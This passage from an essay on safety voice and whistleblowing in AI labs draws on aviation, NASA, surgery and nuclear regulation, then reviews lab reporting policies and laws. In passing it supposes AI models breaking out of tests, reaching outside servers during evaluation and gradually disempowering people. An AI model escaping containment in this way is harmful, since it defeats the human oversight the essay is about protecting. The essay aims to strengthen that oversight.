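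The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought it highly unlikely that officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. The officials said much the same, but with the benefit of hindsight. The Commission's chapter on the history of the booster joint also describes how NASA and Thiokol came to treat damage to the joint as an acceptable risk. A lab could come to treat a model's misbehavior the same way if it has happened in several tests without hurting anyone.

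### Columbia, 2003

In January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia 81 seconds after launch. Engineers could not tell from the launch films how bad the damage was, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) traced three separate requests for pictures to the head of the group that analysed the films, a manager at a contractor, and Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team assessing the damage.

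Two managers began asking the Defense Department about pictures without consulting Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team. Ham asked several senior colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. They said no, and NASA withdrew its request 90 minutes after making it. Ham has said publicly that she did not know the damage team wanted pictures, but the investigators noted that she never asked the team.

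Rocha's colleagues were told that they would need to show a "mandatory" need for the pictures. They couldn't, because only the pictures could show how serious the damage was. Rocha drafted an email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and reminded his managers of NASA's safety posters, which told staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He later said he did not want to jump the chain of command. The next day, someone from another department offered to try another way to get the pictures, but Rocha declined because he thought the managers had made up their minds.

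Rocha sent his manager a request for pictures but withheld his opinion that refusing it was dangerous. His team considered adding a slide about the pictures to its final briefing but decided against it. The engineers stressed how uncertain their analysis was but concluded that it showed no threat to the flight. Several thought that managers took in only the conclusion. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. Pictures might not have saved them, since a rescue would have been difficult and risky.

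NASA also had a safety office outside the shuttle programme's management. Two of its officials, including the most senior, heard about the request for pictures, but one accepted that the foam strike was within normal experience and the other deferred to the shuttle managers. CAIB's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) reports that the programme's safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence. A separate safety team is little use to an objector if it leaves the decision to the managers she is objecting to.

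### Whether crews speak and captains listen

Someone told a superior about the danger before each of the three accidents. This seems to be common. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, analysed cockpit recordings from 172 crashes, with 14,128 turns of conversation. Somebody in the crew raised a safety concern in all but two of the crashes. Colleagues responded well to most concerns, but in 33 accidents they repeatedly ignored or dismissed them. Crews listened less to junior members than to senior ones, and crews whose concerns were poorly received raised fewer.

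Many of the warnings were weakly worded. Before one crash, caused by flying too low, the first officer remarked that he hated "the altitude jumping around". The captain, who was looking for the ground, did not respond.

*Silence That May Kill* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2012) seems to contradict these findings. The 1,751 cockpit and cabin crew it surveyed reported staying silent in half of the situations where they could have spoken up. First officers and pursers, who lead the cabin crew, were silent most often. People feared damaging relationships or being punished, and felt pressure to keep the flight running.

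Noort and colleagues classed an accident as one with voice if anyone in the cockpit made even one remark, while Bienefeld and Grote asked each person about every occasion they remembered. The cockpit recordings also come from flights in which the speaker was about to crash. An engineer worried about a model launch is in no physical danger and has two days to talk herself out of objecting, so the survey is probably the better guide to a lab. The recordings also leave out every flight on which a captain listened and no accident followed, so they can't show how often speaking up works.

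### Crew resource management

In the early 1980s, airlines began training crews in what became crew resource management (CRM). CRM treats everyone in the cockpit as a source of information the captain needs. Before a flight, the captain briefs the crew and asks them to point out mistakes. One pilot flies while the other monitors and calls out anything unexpected. Crews practise emergencies together in a simulator and afterwards discuss who noticed what and when they said it.

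CRM also teaches people to make a challenge stronger in stages. One common version has four, which the evaluation engineer could use like this:

| Stage | What it does | What the engineer could say |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Asks about the problem | "Has anyone looked at the new network result?" |
| Alert | States the danger | "It did a third of the tasks. Earlier models did almost none." |
| Challenge | Asks for a different decision | "I think we should postpone until I've checked it." |
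| Emergency | Stops the work or goes to someone who can | "I'm putting the launch on hold." |

Schreuder's question at Tenerife was a probe. Under CRM, a speaker who gets an unsatisfactory answer must move up a stage, so persisting counts as following procedure rather than a personal attack on the captain. In an emergency, a crew member may need to skip the early stages.

Rank affects how people word objections. Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* studied how pilots in the United States and three European countries correct each other's errors. Among the American pilots, captains tended to give orders and first officers tended to hint. Pilots of both ranks thought the most effective corrections appealed to the crew's shared task, as in "we need to turn now". The engineer could similarly say "we need four more days", which is harder to miss than a hint and easier to accept than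 an order.

CRM training changes how crews behave, but its effect on accidents is harder to establish. A 2008 meta-analysis by O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations and found large improvements in attitudes and behaviour, but too little evidence to judge the effect on safety. In the cockpit recordings, colleagues responded better to concerns after 1981, roughly when CRM began. Crews also raised fewer concerns, perhaps because they no longer had to repeat themselves. Both changes appeared only in countries with low power distance. Aircraft, training and regulation changed in the same decades, so CRM may not be the only cause.

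### Whether Korean culture caused Korean Air's crashes

The best-known argument about culture in the cockpit comes from Malcolm Gladwell's book *Outliers* (2008). Between 1988 and 1998, Korean Air lost 4.79 aircraft per million departures, compared with 0.27 for United Airlines. Gladwell attributed this largely to deference. In his account, junior Korean pilots hinted at dangers instead of stating them, and the airline became safe after it made English its working language, which let crews speak without the markers of rank built into Korean.

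Gladwell's main example is a Korean Air flight that hit a hill while approaching Guam in 1997, killing 228 people. The flight engineer had remarked that the weather radar had been a great help, and he reads this as a veiled warning about the approach. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the captain's poor briefing and handling of the approach, and the other two crew members' failure to monitor and challenge him. It also cited the captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training, but did not blame Korean culture.

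The 1999 crash of a Korean Air cargo flight near London's Stansted Airport fits Gladwell's argument better. *Patient safety in dentistry* uses the crash to explain how a gap in authority can stop junior staff from intervening. The captain, a very experienced former military pilot, was following a faulty instrument. The flight engineer called out that the plane was banking, but the first officer, whose instrument worked, said nothing.

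In 2013, the blog Ask a Korean! accused Gladwell of quoting the Guam recording selectively and of blaming culture for errors that he would explain differently if the pilots were American. Hofstede's power distance index partly supports this criticism, since it puts South Korea at 60, below France at 68. But Gladwell relied on a separate survey of pilots, in which South Koreans scored near the top.

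Using cockpit recordings, Noort and colleagues found that each extra point on Hofstede's power distance index raised by about 3% the odds that investigators blamed the crew's interaction. South Korea scores 20 points above the United States, which implies odds about 84% higher (1.031²⁰ = 1.84). The same gap implies that the odds of a junior crew member raising a concern would be about 15% lower. Captains in high power distance countries were not noticeably worse at listening.

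Power distance therefore probably matters, but an effect of this size can't explain either a loss rate 17 times United's or the recovery that followed. Korean Air changed its training, management and procedures, then flew for two decades without a fatal crash. Korean culture did not change that much in so short a time. Research summarised by Geraghty, in *PS in Aviation (Special Edition)*, also found that the gap in power between two crew members affects voice more than their culture does. A lab worried about deference in one of its offices should look first at how that office runs its meetings.

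### Briefings and checklists in surgery

For *Error, stress, and teamwork in medicine and aviation*, Sexton, Thomas and Helmreich (2000) surveyed 1,033 hospital staff in five countries and more than 30,000 airline crew. Almost all the pilots (97%) rejected hierarchies in which senior people aren't open to input from juniors, but only 55% of the senior surgeons did. The senior surgeons were also more likely to deny that tiredness affected their work (70%, compared with 26% of the pilots).

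In a French survey of 303 operating-room staff, *Attitudes Toward Patient Safety in Operating Rooms*, 80% said they would speak up about a problem regardless of who might be affected, but 45% agreed that junior members should not question senior people's decisions. The survey measured attitudes, which can differ from behaviour. Senior staff may not notice that junior staff find it hard to object. In a Sri Lankan study, *Interprofessional work in operating rooms*, junior surgeons and nurses held back their concerns, while senior surgeons thought that clear roles left less need for questions.

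The World Health Organization's surgical checklist gives junior staff fixed moments to speak. The team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. At the second pause, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each state their concerns about the operation. Because the checklist requires these pauses, a nurse can ask for one without challenging the surgeon.

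In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and serious complications from 11% to 7%. Urbach and colleagues (2014) found a much smaller effect in 101 Ontario hospitals, most of which had adopted checklists because the government required them to report on their use. Deaths there fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that chance could explain. Hospitals that volunteer for a trial may use a checklist more seriously than those required to report using one.

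*Barriers and enablers to utilisation of the WHO surgical safety checklist* reports that some surgeons at a hospital in Zambia saw the checklist as a delay and accused staff who suggested using it of wanting to waste time. Those staff became reluctant to suggest it again.

Briefings and team training together may achieve more. In 2010, Neily and colleagues compared 74 US veterans' hospitals that had completed a programme based on CRM with 34 that had not. Surgical deaths fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and 7% in the others. However, the hospitals were not assigned at random. PSNet's *Aviation Safety Methods* also points out that hospitals adopted aviation's methods before anyone had settled whether and how they help patients.

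### Training juniors or changing how seniors behave

Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 55 medical students to assist in a simulated operation with a surgeon who either encouraged them to speak up or discouraged them from doing so. The surgeon then gave a plainly mistaken instruction. In the encouraged group, 82% of students challenged it, compared with 30% in the discouraged group.

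Small differences in how leaders speak may also affect whether staff speak up. Weiss and colleagues (2018) observed teams in simulated medical emergencies. Junior doctors spoke up more when the senior doctor talked about what "we" were doing, and nurses spoke up more when the doctor explicitly asked for their views. The senior doctors chose their own wording, so existing good teamwork may explain both how they spoke and why others spoke up.

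Training junior staff to speak up has weaker results. Raemer and colleagues (2016) gave practising anaesthetists a 50-minute workshop on speaking up, then put them in a simulated operation with several chances to do it. They did no better than colleagues who had not yet taken the workshop. A 2020 review by O'Donovan and McAuliffe found only 14 studies of attempts to improve speaking up or psychological safety in healthcare, and their results were mixed.

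The students' careers did not depend on that surgeon, and a real superior's reputation could affect staff more than a few encouraging words. Still, a lab with only one afternoon for training should probably use it to train the people who chair launch meetings.

Hospitals do seem to have improved over a longer period, though most staff still don't say they speak up after two decades of safety campaigns. In AACN's *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026), a survey of more than 3,500 clinicians and administrators, 32% said they speak up when they see colleagues doing something potentially harmful, up from 10% in 2005.

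### Formal dissent and the right to stop work

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, lets its own staff dispute its decisions through a procedure for differing professional opinions:

1. The employee first discusses the disagreement with a manager.
2. If that fails, the employee writes down the agency's position, their own view and what could go wrong.
3. The agency appoints a panel of people who were not involved in the decision. The employee can propose one of them.
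4. The panel investigates and reports to a senior manager, who decides in writing.
5. The employee can appeal to a more senior official, and can ask for the file to be made public.

A separate procedure lets staff refuse to endorse a document while it is still a draft. Both procedures give the objector a written answer, which Boisjoly and Rocha never got. But a formal opinion does not normally suspend the decision, and the process takes months. In 2013, the inspector Michael Peck filed a formal opinion arguing that the Diablo Canyon plant in California did not meet the earthquake rules in its licence. The agency rejected the argument and an appeal, the plant kept running, and the file became public. Nobody has compared similar agencies with and without the procedure, so it is hard to say whether it makes plants safer.

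Some industries let any worker stop a job. On Toyota's production lines, a worker who sees a defect pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the next station. Pulling the cord therefore usually causes little disruption, and supervisors see workers do it many times a day.

Oil companies give their workers a similar right, but using it can halt a very expensive operation. If people use it only in a catastrophe, a junior worker has to be sure there is one before stopping work. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon rig had the authority to stop work in April 2010, but Noort and colleagues cite the rig as a case in which contractors did not raise their concerns about a pressure test. The well blew out and 11 people died.

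### A launch meeting for the evaluation engineer

The engineer's company could hold a launch meeting on Wednesday afternoon, the day before the launch, run by someone who neither owns the launch date nor manages her:

1. **Written views.** By noon, everyone who ran or read a safety test sends the chair one page. It begins with "launch", "postpone" or "unsure" and gives the main reason. Nobody sees anyone else's page until all of them are in.
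2. **The default.** The chief executive opens by asking for reasons to wait. The chair reminds everyone that the launch waits if a sign of severe danger is still unexplained.
3. **Juniors first.** People speak in order of rank, starting with the most junior. The chief executive speaks last.
4. **A named objector.** The person with the most serious doubt presents the case for waiting. If nobody has one, the chair names someone in advance and gives them a day and some computing power to look for problems.
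5. **Recorded answers.** A note-taker writes down each objection in the objector's own words. A named person answers it, and the objector records whether the answer is good enough. The chief executive and the board receive the full list.
6. **The right to hold.** Anyone who tested the model can delay the launch once, for up to four days. Only the chief executive can end the delay early, and has to give the board written reasons.

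The engineer writes that the launch should be postponed because the model completed a third of the network tasks when given more time. She adds that her set-up may be at fault and that she needs four days to check. The vice-president replies that earlier tests found nothing. The engineer marks this reply as inadequate because those tests gave the model less time. She places a hold, and the launch moves to Monday.

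Written views come first because opinions spread quickly once a senior person has spoken. Suppose five people each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a real problem. If they all write down what they noticed, the chance that at least one doubt reaches the meeting is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the vice-president first argues for launching and each person with a doubt then has a 50% chance of keeping quiet, the chance falls to 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%.

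The default matters because, as at Thiokol, neither side can prove its case in time. After Columbia, NASA adopted the principle that "anomalies should be considered problems until proven otherwise". The engineer and the vice-president don't have to agree on how likely the danger is. Suppose a four-day delay for a check costs $5 million, and the check would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 0.5%, so a vice-president who thinks it is only 2% should still wait.

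The steps vary in how well evidence supports them, and people can go through the motions of any of them:

| Step | Evidence | How it becomes a ritual |
|---|---|---|
| Written views | Indirect, from experiments on group decisions | People copy last month's page or agree on their answers beforehand |
| Asking for reasons to wait | One good experiment, with students | The chief executive reads out the question and looks at the clock |
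| Juniors first | Plausible but little tested | Managers tell junior staff what to say |
| Named objector | Experiments favour sincere objectors | The same person objects every time, and nobody listens |
| Recorded answers | Accident investigations, but no trials | Every answer becomes "noted" |
| Right to hold | Mostly experience in other industries | Nobody uses it, or the first person to use it suffers |

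The case for collecting written views before a discussion comes from experiments that gave each member of a group different information, as in the murder mystery described earlier. Lu and colleagues pooled 65 such studies in 2012 and found that groups whose key facts were scattered among members were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. The groups with scattered facts spent most of their time discussing information that members already shared. Having members write down everything they know beforehand should help, though most of these studies did not test this.

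Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that people who sincerely disagreed with a group prompted more original thinking than people assigned to play devil's advocate. When naming an objector, the chair should choose someone who has a real doubt. If nobody has one, an assigned objector with a day to run tests may find a real reason to object.

Testers' right to hold a launch will sometimes delay a safe one. If a lab launches 20 models a year and testers hold a quarter of them for four days each, the holds add up to 20 days of delay. Executives should agree to that number in advance, or they will treat the fifth hold as an abuse of the right. According to NASA's summary in its response, the investigators of the Columbia accident wanted a stronger safeguard, an independent technical authority with complete control over safety requirements and any waivers. At a lab, such an authority could decide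 whether to end a hold, so that the chief executive would not have to judge a delay to their own launch.

A lab can check whether staff still feel able to object in the meeting. If ten launches pass without a written doubt or hold, the chair should find out whether people have given up on objecting. The chair could also occasionally put a deliberate error in the test summary, such as a missing result, and see whether anyone mentions it. Airlines do something similar when they give crews faults to find in a simulator.

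### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

AI researchers may disagree about whether completing a third of the network tasks is dangerous, or even whether the test measures anything important, whereas pilots agree that two aircraft should not be on the same runway. In this respect the engineer's position is closer to Boisjoly's than to Schreuder's, because the shuttle engineers also had incomplete data and colleagues who read it differently. A lab can reduce the problem by writing down before each test which result would delay a launch.

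Labs also get slower feedback than people do in aviation or surgery. A captain who ignores a warning may learn within seconds that it was right, and a surgeon usually learns within days. A lab may never find out that its model helped someone break into a network. Airlines make millions of flights a year, so they can see whether a change in procedure reduces errors, but a lab that launches a few models a year can't learn much from its own record, especially if the worst outcomes are rare.

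Pilots also face more personal risk from their decisions than lab executives do. *Patient safety in dentistry* points out that pilots often become victims of their own decisions, while doctors rarely do. Lab executives are more like doctors, since most of the harm from a bad launch would fall on outsiders.

Unlike a pilot who refuses to fly an unsafe aircraft, AI evaluators can't cite a licence, a legal duty or a regulator, and they have no professional body that would take their side. Copying the NRC's procedure would not fill this gap, because the NRC is itself a regulator. Peck worked for an agency that earned nothing from keeping Diablo Canyon open, while the evaluation engineer would be objecting inside the company that profits from the launch. Nuclear plants have their own channels for staff concerns, but a regulator with inspectors on site backs those channels.

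Secrecy also prevents labs from learning from each other. Airlines everywhere could study the Tenerife crash because Spain published its findings, and the aviation industry collects confidential reports of near misses. No official body publishes who said what before a lab's launch.

Writers in 2025 and 2026 disagree about how much AI labs should borrow from other industries. David Robinson makes the most direct case for the comparison, calling for labs to work like nuclear plants. Simon Mylius supports part of that case in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). STPA, a method from safety-critical engineering, traces how people and automatic controls could let a system become unsafe. Mylius applied it to a published plan for controlling an AI system and found causes of failure that less structured analysis might miss. This suggests that some of the other industries'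 tools work on AI, but the exercise was on paper and did not test whether staff would speak up.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse have to be downstream of the model, for example in the security of the networks attackers might target, because a developer can't foresee every use. If they are right, the engineer's launch meeting would catch only some of the danger. It would still matter for dangers that arise inside the lab, such as a model that breaks out of a test.

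*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could gradually lose control of their economy and institutions as AI takes their place, without any sudden disaster. No single launch would then look like the one to stop, and there would be no accident to investigate. A meeting about a single launch can't deal with that kind of risk, so a lab would also need a regular occasion for junior staff to object to its overall direction.

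## Setting up reporting channels and protecting those who use them

A launch meeting won't help the evaluation engineer if her manager keeps her out of it, or if her concern is about the chief executive. In either case she needs an internal reporting channel, but she is unlikely to use it unless she expects her report to reach someone who can act on it and expects to keep her job afterwards. The lab controls most of what shapes those expectations, and in some places the law also gives her some minimum protection.

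### How aviation persuades pilots to report mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report such incidents, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead.

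A pilot who has made a mistake can send NASA a form describing it. An analyst reads the form and may phone with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form with the pilot's name on it as dated proof of filing, removes other identifying details and adds the account to a public database. NASA also warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards. The FAA can't use a report as evidence against the pilot unless it concerns a crime or an accident.

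The FAA may still learn of the mistake in another way and record a violation. It will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot meets these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent the report within ten days.

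A lab could offer similar immunity to staff who report their own mistakes. Suppose a colleague of the engineer accidentally leaves a test environment connected to the internet, and the model reaches an outside server. The colleague may be the only person who knows, and he has the most to lose by admitting it. A written promise not to discipline anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake would give him a reason to report it.

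This kind of immunity would not help the engineer, who has made no mistake and fears the managers whose launch she would delay. NASA's system doesn't protect pilots from their employers either. Its anonymity also depends on having many possible reporters. Thousands of pilots could have written an account of a bad approach to a busy airport, but only two people at a lab may have read the log of a particular test. The most useful lesson for a lab is to keep the people who receive reports separate from those who can punish the reporter.

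### Designing the channel

Many companies send reports to their lawyers, who have to act in the company's interest rather than the reporter's. A compliance team has less of a conflict of interest, but usually still answers to executives. An outside firm can take reports and keep names secret, but probably can't judge whether a network test is alarming. A lab could have an outside firm remove the reporter's name and pass the report to a technical reviewer who answers to a board committee.

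An anonymous channel needs to carry messages both ways, because the reviewer will have questions about the engineer's set-up. Reporting software does this with a private mailbox that the engineer opens with a code. The software hides her name, but the details of her report may still identify her. The lab should tell staff about this risk, and can reduce it by letting more people see test logs, so that the details could have come from any of them.

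If someone accuses an executive, neither that executive nor anyone below them should see the report or choose the investigator. The software should send it straight to the board committee. Otherwise, a compliance officer has to decide whether to bypass the chief executive, and may stay silent for the same reasons an engineer might. The committee offers limited protection if the accused executive controls the board, so staff also need to know which regulator they can approach.

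Speed matters more for a safety objection than for most complaints. If the engineer files a report on Tuesday evening and the company has two business days to acknowledge it, the reply may come on Thursday, when the model launches, and an update after 30 days would be far too late. Such timetables suit investigations of past misconduct. An objection to a pending launch has to reach someone with the authority to stop it within hours, and the launch should wait until that person has answered. The engineer should receive the answer and the reasons for it, and be able to record whether it addresses her concern.

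The board should see each serious concern in the reporter's own words, along with the answer and how long it took. A count of concerns alone would be ambiguous. Someone should also check the reporter's pay, projects and access to computing power for at least a year, because a manager may wait before retaliating. None of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) earned any credit for this kind of monitoring.

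### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, covers any good-faith concern that the company's AI could harm customers, third parties or society. Staff don't have to show that anyone broke a rule. The examples include new risks from a model's capabilities, so the engineer's result would qualify. She could go to the compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which lets compliance staff reply without learning who she is.

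OpenAI handles these concerns differently from misconduct such as fraud or harassment. Compliance staff and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can choose whether to pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not "a formal investigation". The engineer might therefore learn that the right people had considered the launch, but not why they thought it was safe.

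OpenAI gives deadlines only in its procedure for misconduct, where it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises only to tell the reporter when the review has ended. An assessor should ask which deadlines OpenAI applies in practice.

OpenAI defines retaliation as any adverse action that is taken because someone used their rights under the policy, or that is intended to discourage people from raising concerns. The definition includes subtle forms, such as a pattern of isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A company needs an exception like this, because otherwise nobody who had filed a report could receive a bad review. But Burris found that challenging existing practice can itself lower someone's ratings. A manager could sincerely rate the engineer lower because she objected,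 and the company might then treat the rating as honest feedback.

The policy also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and using unapproved communication channels as misconduct. Staff who discuss a safety concern with outsiders may therefore be exercising their rights and breaking a rule at the same time. The October dismissals exposed this kind of uncertainty.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise

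Anthropic has published a narrower policy, which covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company handles other misconduct under internal policies that outsiders can't read. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software, and reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer.

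The officer is also one of the two people who approve a model's safeguards, so someone who thinks an approval broke the policy may be reporting it to a person who signed it. The president, Daniela Amodei, is the sister of the chief executive, who is the other signatory. Anthropic updated the policy in early 2026, adding more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. An assessor should check whether any of the new channels leads to a director who had no part in the approval.

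Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, though Google publishes a general code of conduct. DeepMind described its internal rules in response to a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute. It said that staff can report to a board member, an ethics officer or an outside party, among others, and that its rules cover safety concerns even if nobody has broken a specific policy. It also reported deadlines of seven days for an acknowledgement, 30 days for an update and 90 days for an outcome. Staff can go to regulators if the company misses these deadlines. In 2026, DeepMind reported no changes.

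These are the strongest stated deadlines of the three, but outsiders have only DeepMind's survey answers as evidence for them. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Google 0 out of 10 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 2 for giving feedback within three months, scores that are hard to reconcile with those answers.

### How outside groups rate the policies

The Future of Life Institute rated policies on 29 criteria, using public documents and companies' survey answers:

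| Company | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 |
| Google | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 |
| Meta | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 |
| Alibaba, Mistral | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | 0.0 |

The differences among the top three are too small to rank them. OpenAI received 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy describes it. A score of 10 on that criterion would raise its average to about 5.6. DeepSeek did not return the survey and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions, so their zeros mean that the assessors found no public information.

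AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier lab had published. AIWI had made 13 recommendations about the previous version, and it judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of them. The remaining gaps included having no way to appeal and not knowing how independent the compliance team is from executives. AIWI also warned that the promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding. American technology companies usually employ staff "at will", which lets them dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid.

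A published policy doesn't show that the channel works. AIWI's *AI Companies* distinguishes between publishing a policy and publishing evidence of its results, such as how many reporters later left the company and whether staff trust the system. No frontier lab had published such evidence, and all nine companies in the July index scored 0 for measuring effectiveness. Publishing such evidence is feasible, as 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

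Meta shows how far a company's conduct can diverge from its policy. It received full marks for listing the kinds of retaliation it forbids, yet it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. At another company, which AIWI does not name, a former insider said managers automatically learned when someone took whistleblowing training. Staff there could have revealed their interest in the channel by finding out how it worked.

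The Future of Life Institute suggests a more direct test of a lab's culture. To pass, a lab would need at least 70% of staff to agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible cases of retaliation in the past two years. The institute's latest assessment used evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it does not cover OpenAI's October dismissals.

### What the law protects

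California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and protects whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a concern to a manager, the state's attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An example of such a risk is a cyberattack that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

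Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. They must send the person who reported a concern monthly updates, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, withholding a report from any officer or director accused in it. AIWI found no commitment to monthly updates or quarterly reports in OpenAI's policy, though OpenAI may provide them in practice. An assessor can ask to see the last quarterly report.

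SB 53 probably covers the engineer's job, but she thinks there is an even chance that her set-up is faulty. A court might have to decide whether, with that much doubt, she has reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger. She would have better evidence after the four-day check, but by then the model would have launched. OpenAI's policy suits an uncertain warning better because it covers any good-faith concern, though its promises are harder to enforce.

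A 2019 European Union directive protects people who report breaches of EU law they learn about through work. Since August 2026, it has covered reports of AI Act breaches. The directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. Staff may also go straight to a regulator. In November 2025, the EU opened a secure tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

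The directive protects people who report lawbreaking, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so launching a model with an obvious unaddressed danger could breach the Act. Google DeepMind's London staff rely on British law, which protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and shows a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law.

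The United States has no federal law specifically protecting AI whistleblowers. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill from six senators, would fill much of this gap. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, and employers could not force the case into private arbitration. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the committee responsible for it. But Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, updated in June 2026, shows no action since the bill went to that committee in May 2025. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

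Existing federal laws help in some cases. For example, a company that misleads investors about safety may be breaking securities law. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the main law protecting financial whistleblowers, the Dodd-Frank Act, doesn't cover people who report only to their employer. An engineer who tries the internal channel first may therefore have less protection than one who goes straight to the regulator.

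### Who remains uncovered

Protection depends heavily on the speaker's job, location and audience:

| Who speaks, and to whom | Likely protection |
|---|---|
| The evaluation engineer, in California, tells a manager about a catastrophic danger | SB 53, if she has reasonable cause |
| A product engineer in California reads the same log and tells the same manager | General California law, but only if they reasonably believe the company is breaking the law |
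| A contractor in California runs the test and tells the lab | Probably not SB 53, which covers employees |
| An engineer in Paris reports a breach of the AI Act to a regulator | The EU directive |
| A researcher in London tells their employer about a danger to the public | British whistleblower law |
| Any of them tells a journalist | Little in the US; limited protection in the EU and UK |

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly. Illinois's SB 315 has provisions that closely match SB 53's, so it would leave similar gaps.

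Legal protection also works slowly. A dismissed engineer on a work visa may have to leave the country long before a court could reinstate her, which is another reason for a lab to keep sponsoring staff during a dispute. Informal penalties are hard to prove, so a lab could require managers to justify any change they make to someone's work in the year after that person reports a concern.

### What happened to past whistleblowers

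To learn how whistleblowers fare, Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a non-profit that supports them. About three-quarters of the cases were American, and at least 90% involved insiders, most of them executives or mid-level employees.

Employers or others retaliated against 17 of the 30 people (57%). Missing information leaves another three cases uncertain, so the share could be as high as 67%. Harassment was the most common form of retaliation (27% to 37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20% to 30%). Only four people (13%) tried to stay anonymous, and two of them were later identified.

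The engineer can't estimate her own chance of a penalty from these figures, because they come from well-known cases, which aren't typical. Retaliation makes a better news story and often leads to a lawsuit, which leaves records. Suppose 1,000 people blow the whistle and employers punish 200 of them. If 5% of the punished cases become well known, compared with 1% of the others, ten well-known cases will involve retaliation and eight won't. The retaliation rate among well-known cases will then be 56%, although the true rate is 20%.

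Selecting famous cases also makes anonymity look rarer than it is, since people who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, and also that their sample favours successful cases. It leaves out people who spoke up and achieved nothing, some of whom may have suffered more than those in the sample. The true rate of retaliation could therefore be higher or lower than the rate they found.

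Half of the 30 people first reported the problem internally, but at least 83% made their final report to someone outside the organization. Successful internal reports seldom become public, so these figures don't show that internal channels usually fail.

According to US securities regulator figures cited by AIWI, about 75% of whistleblowers who won awards had reported internally first, as had 95% of people in documented retaliation cases. Comparing these figures may overstate the risk of reporting internally, because award winners may not be typical of all whistleblowers. If 75% of all whistleblowers started internally, they would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't ((0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) = 6.3). If 90% did, the ratio would be only about two. Some added risk is plausible, because an employer can punish only the people it knows about. AIWI advises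 staff to see an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern. A lab that wants staff to use its channel could pay for that advice without asking who took it.

### The Right to Warn and the case for secrecy

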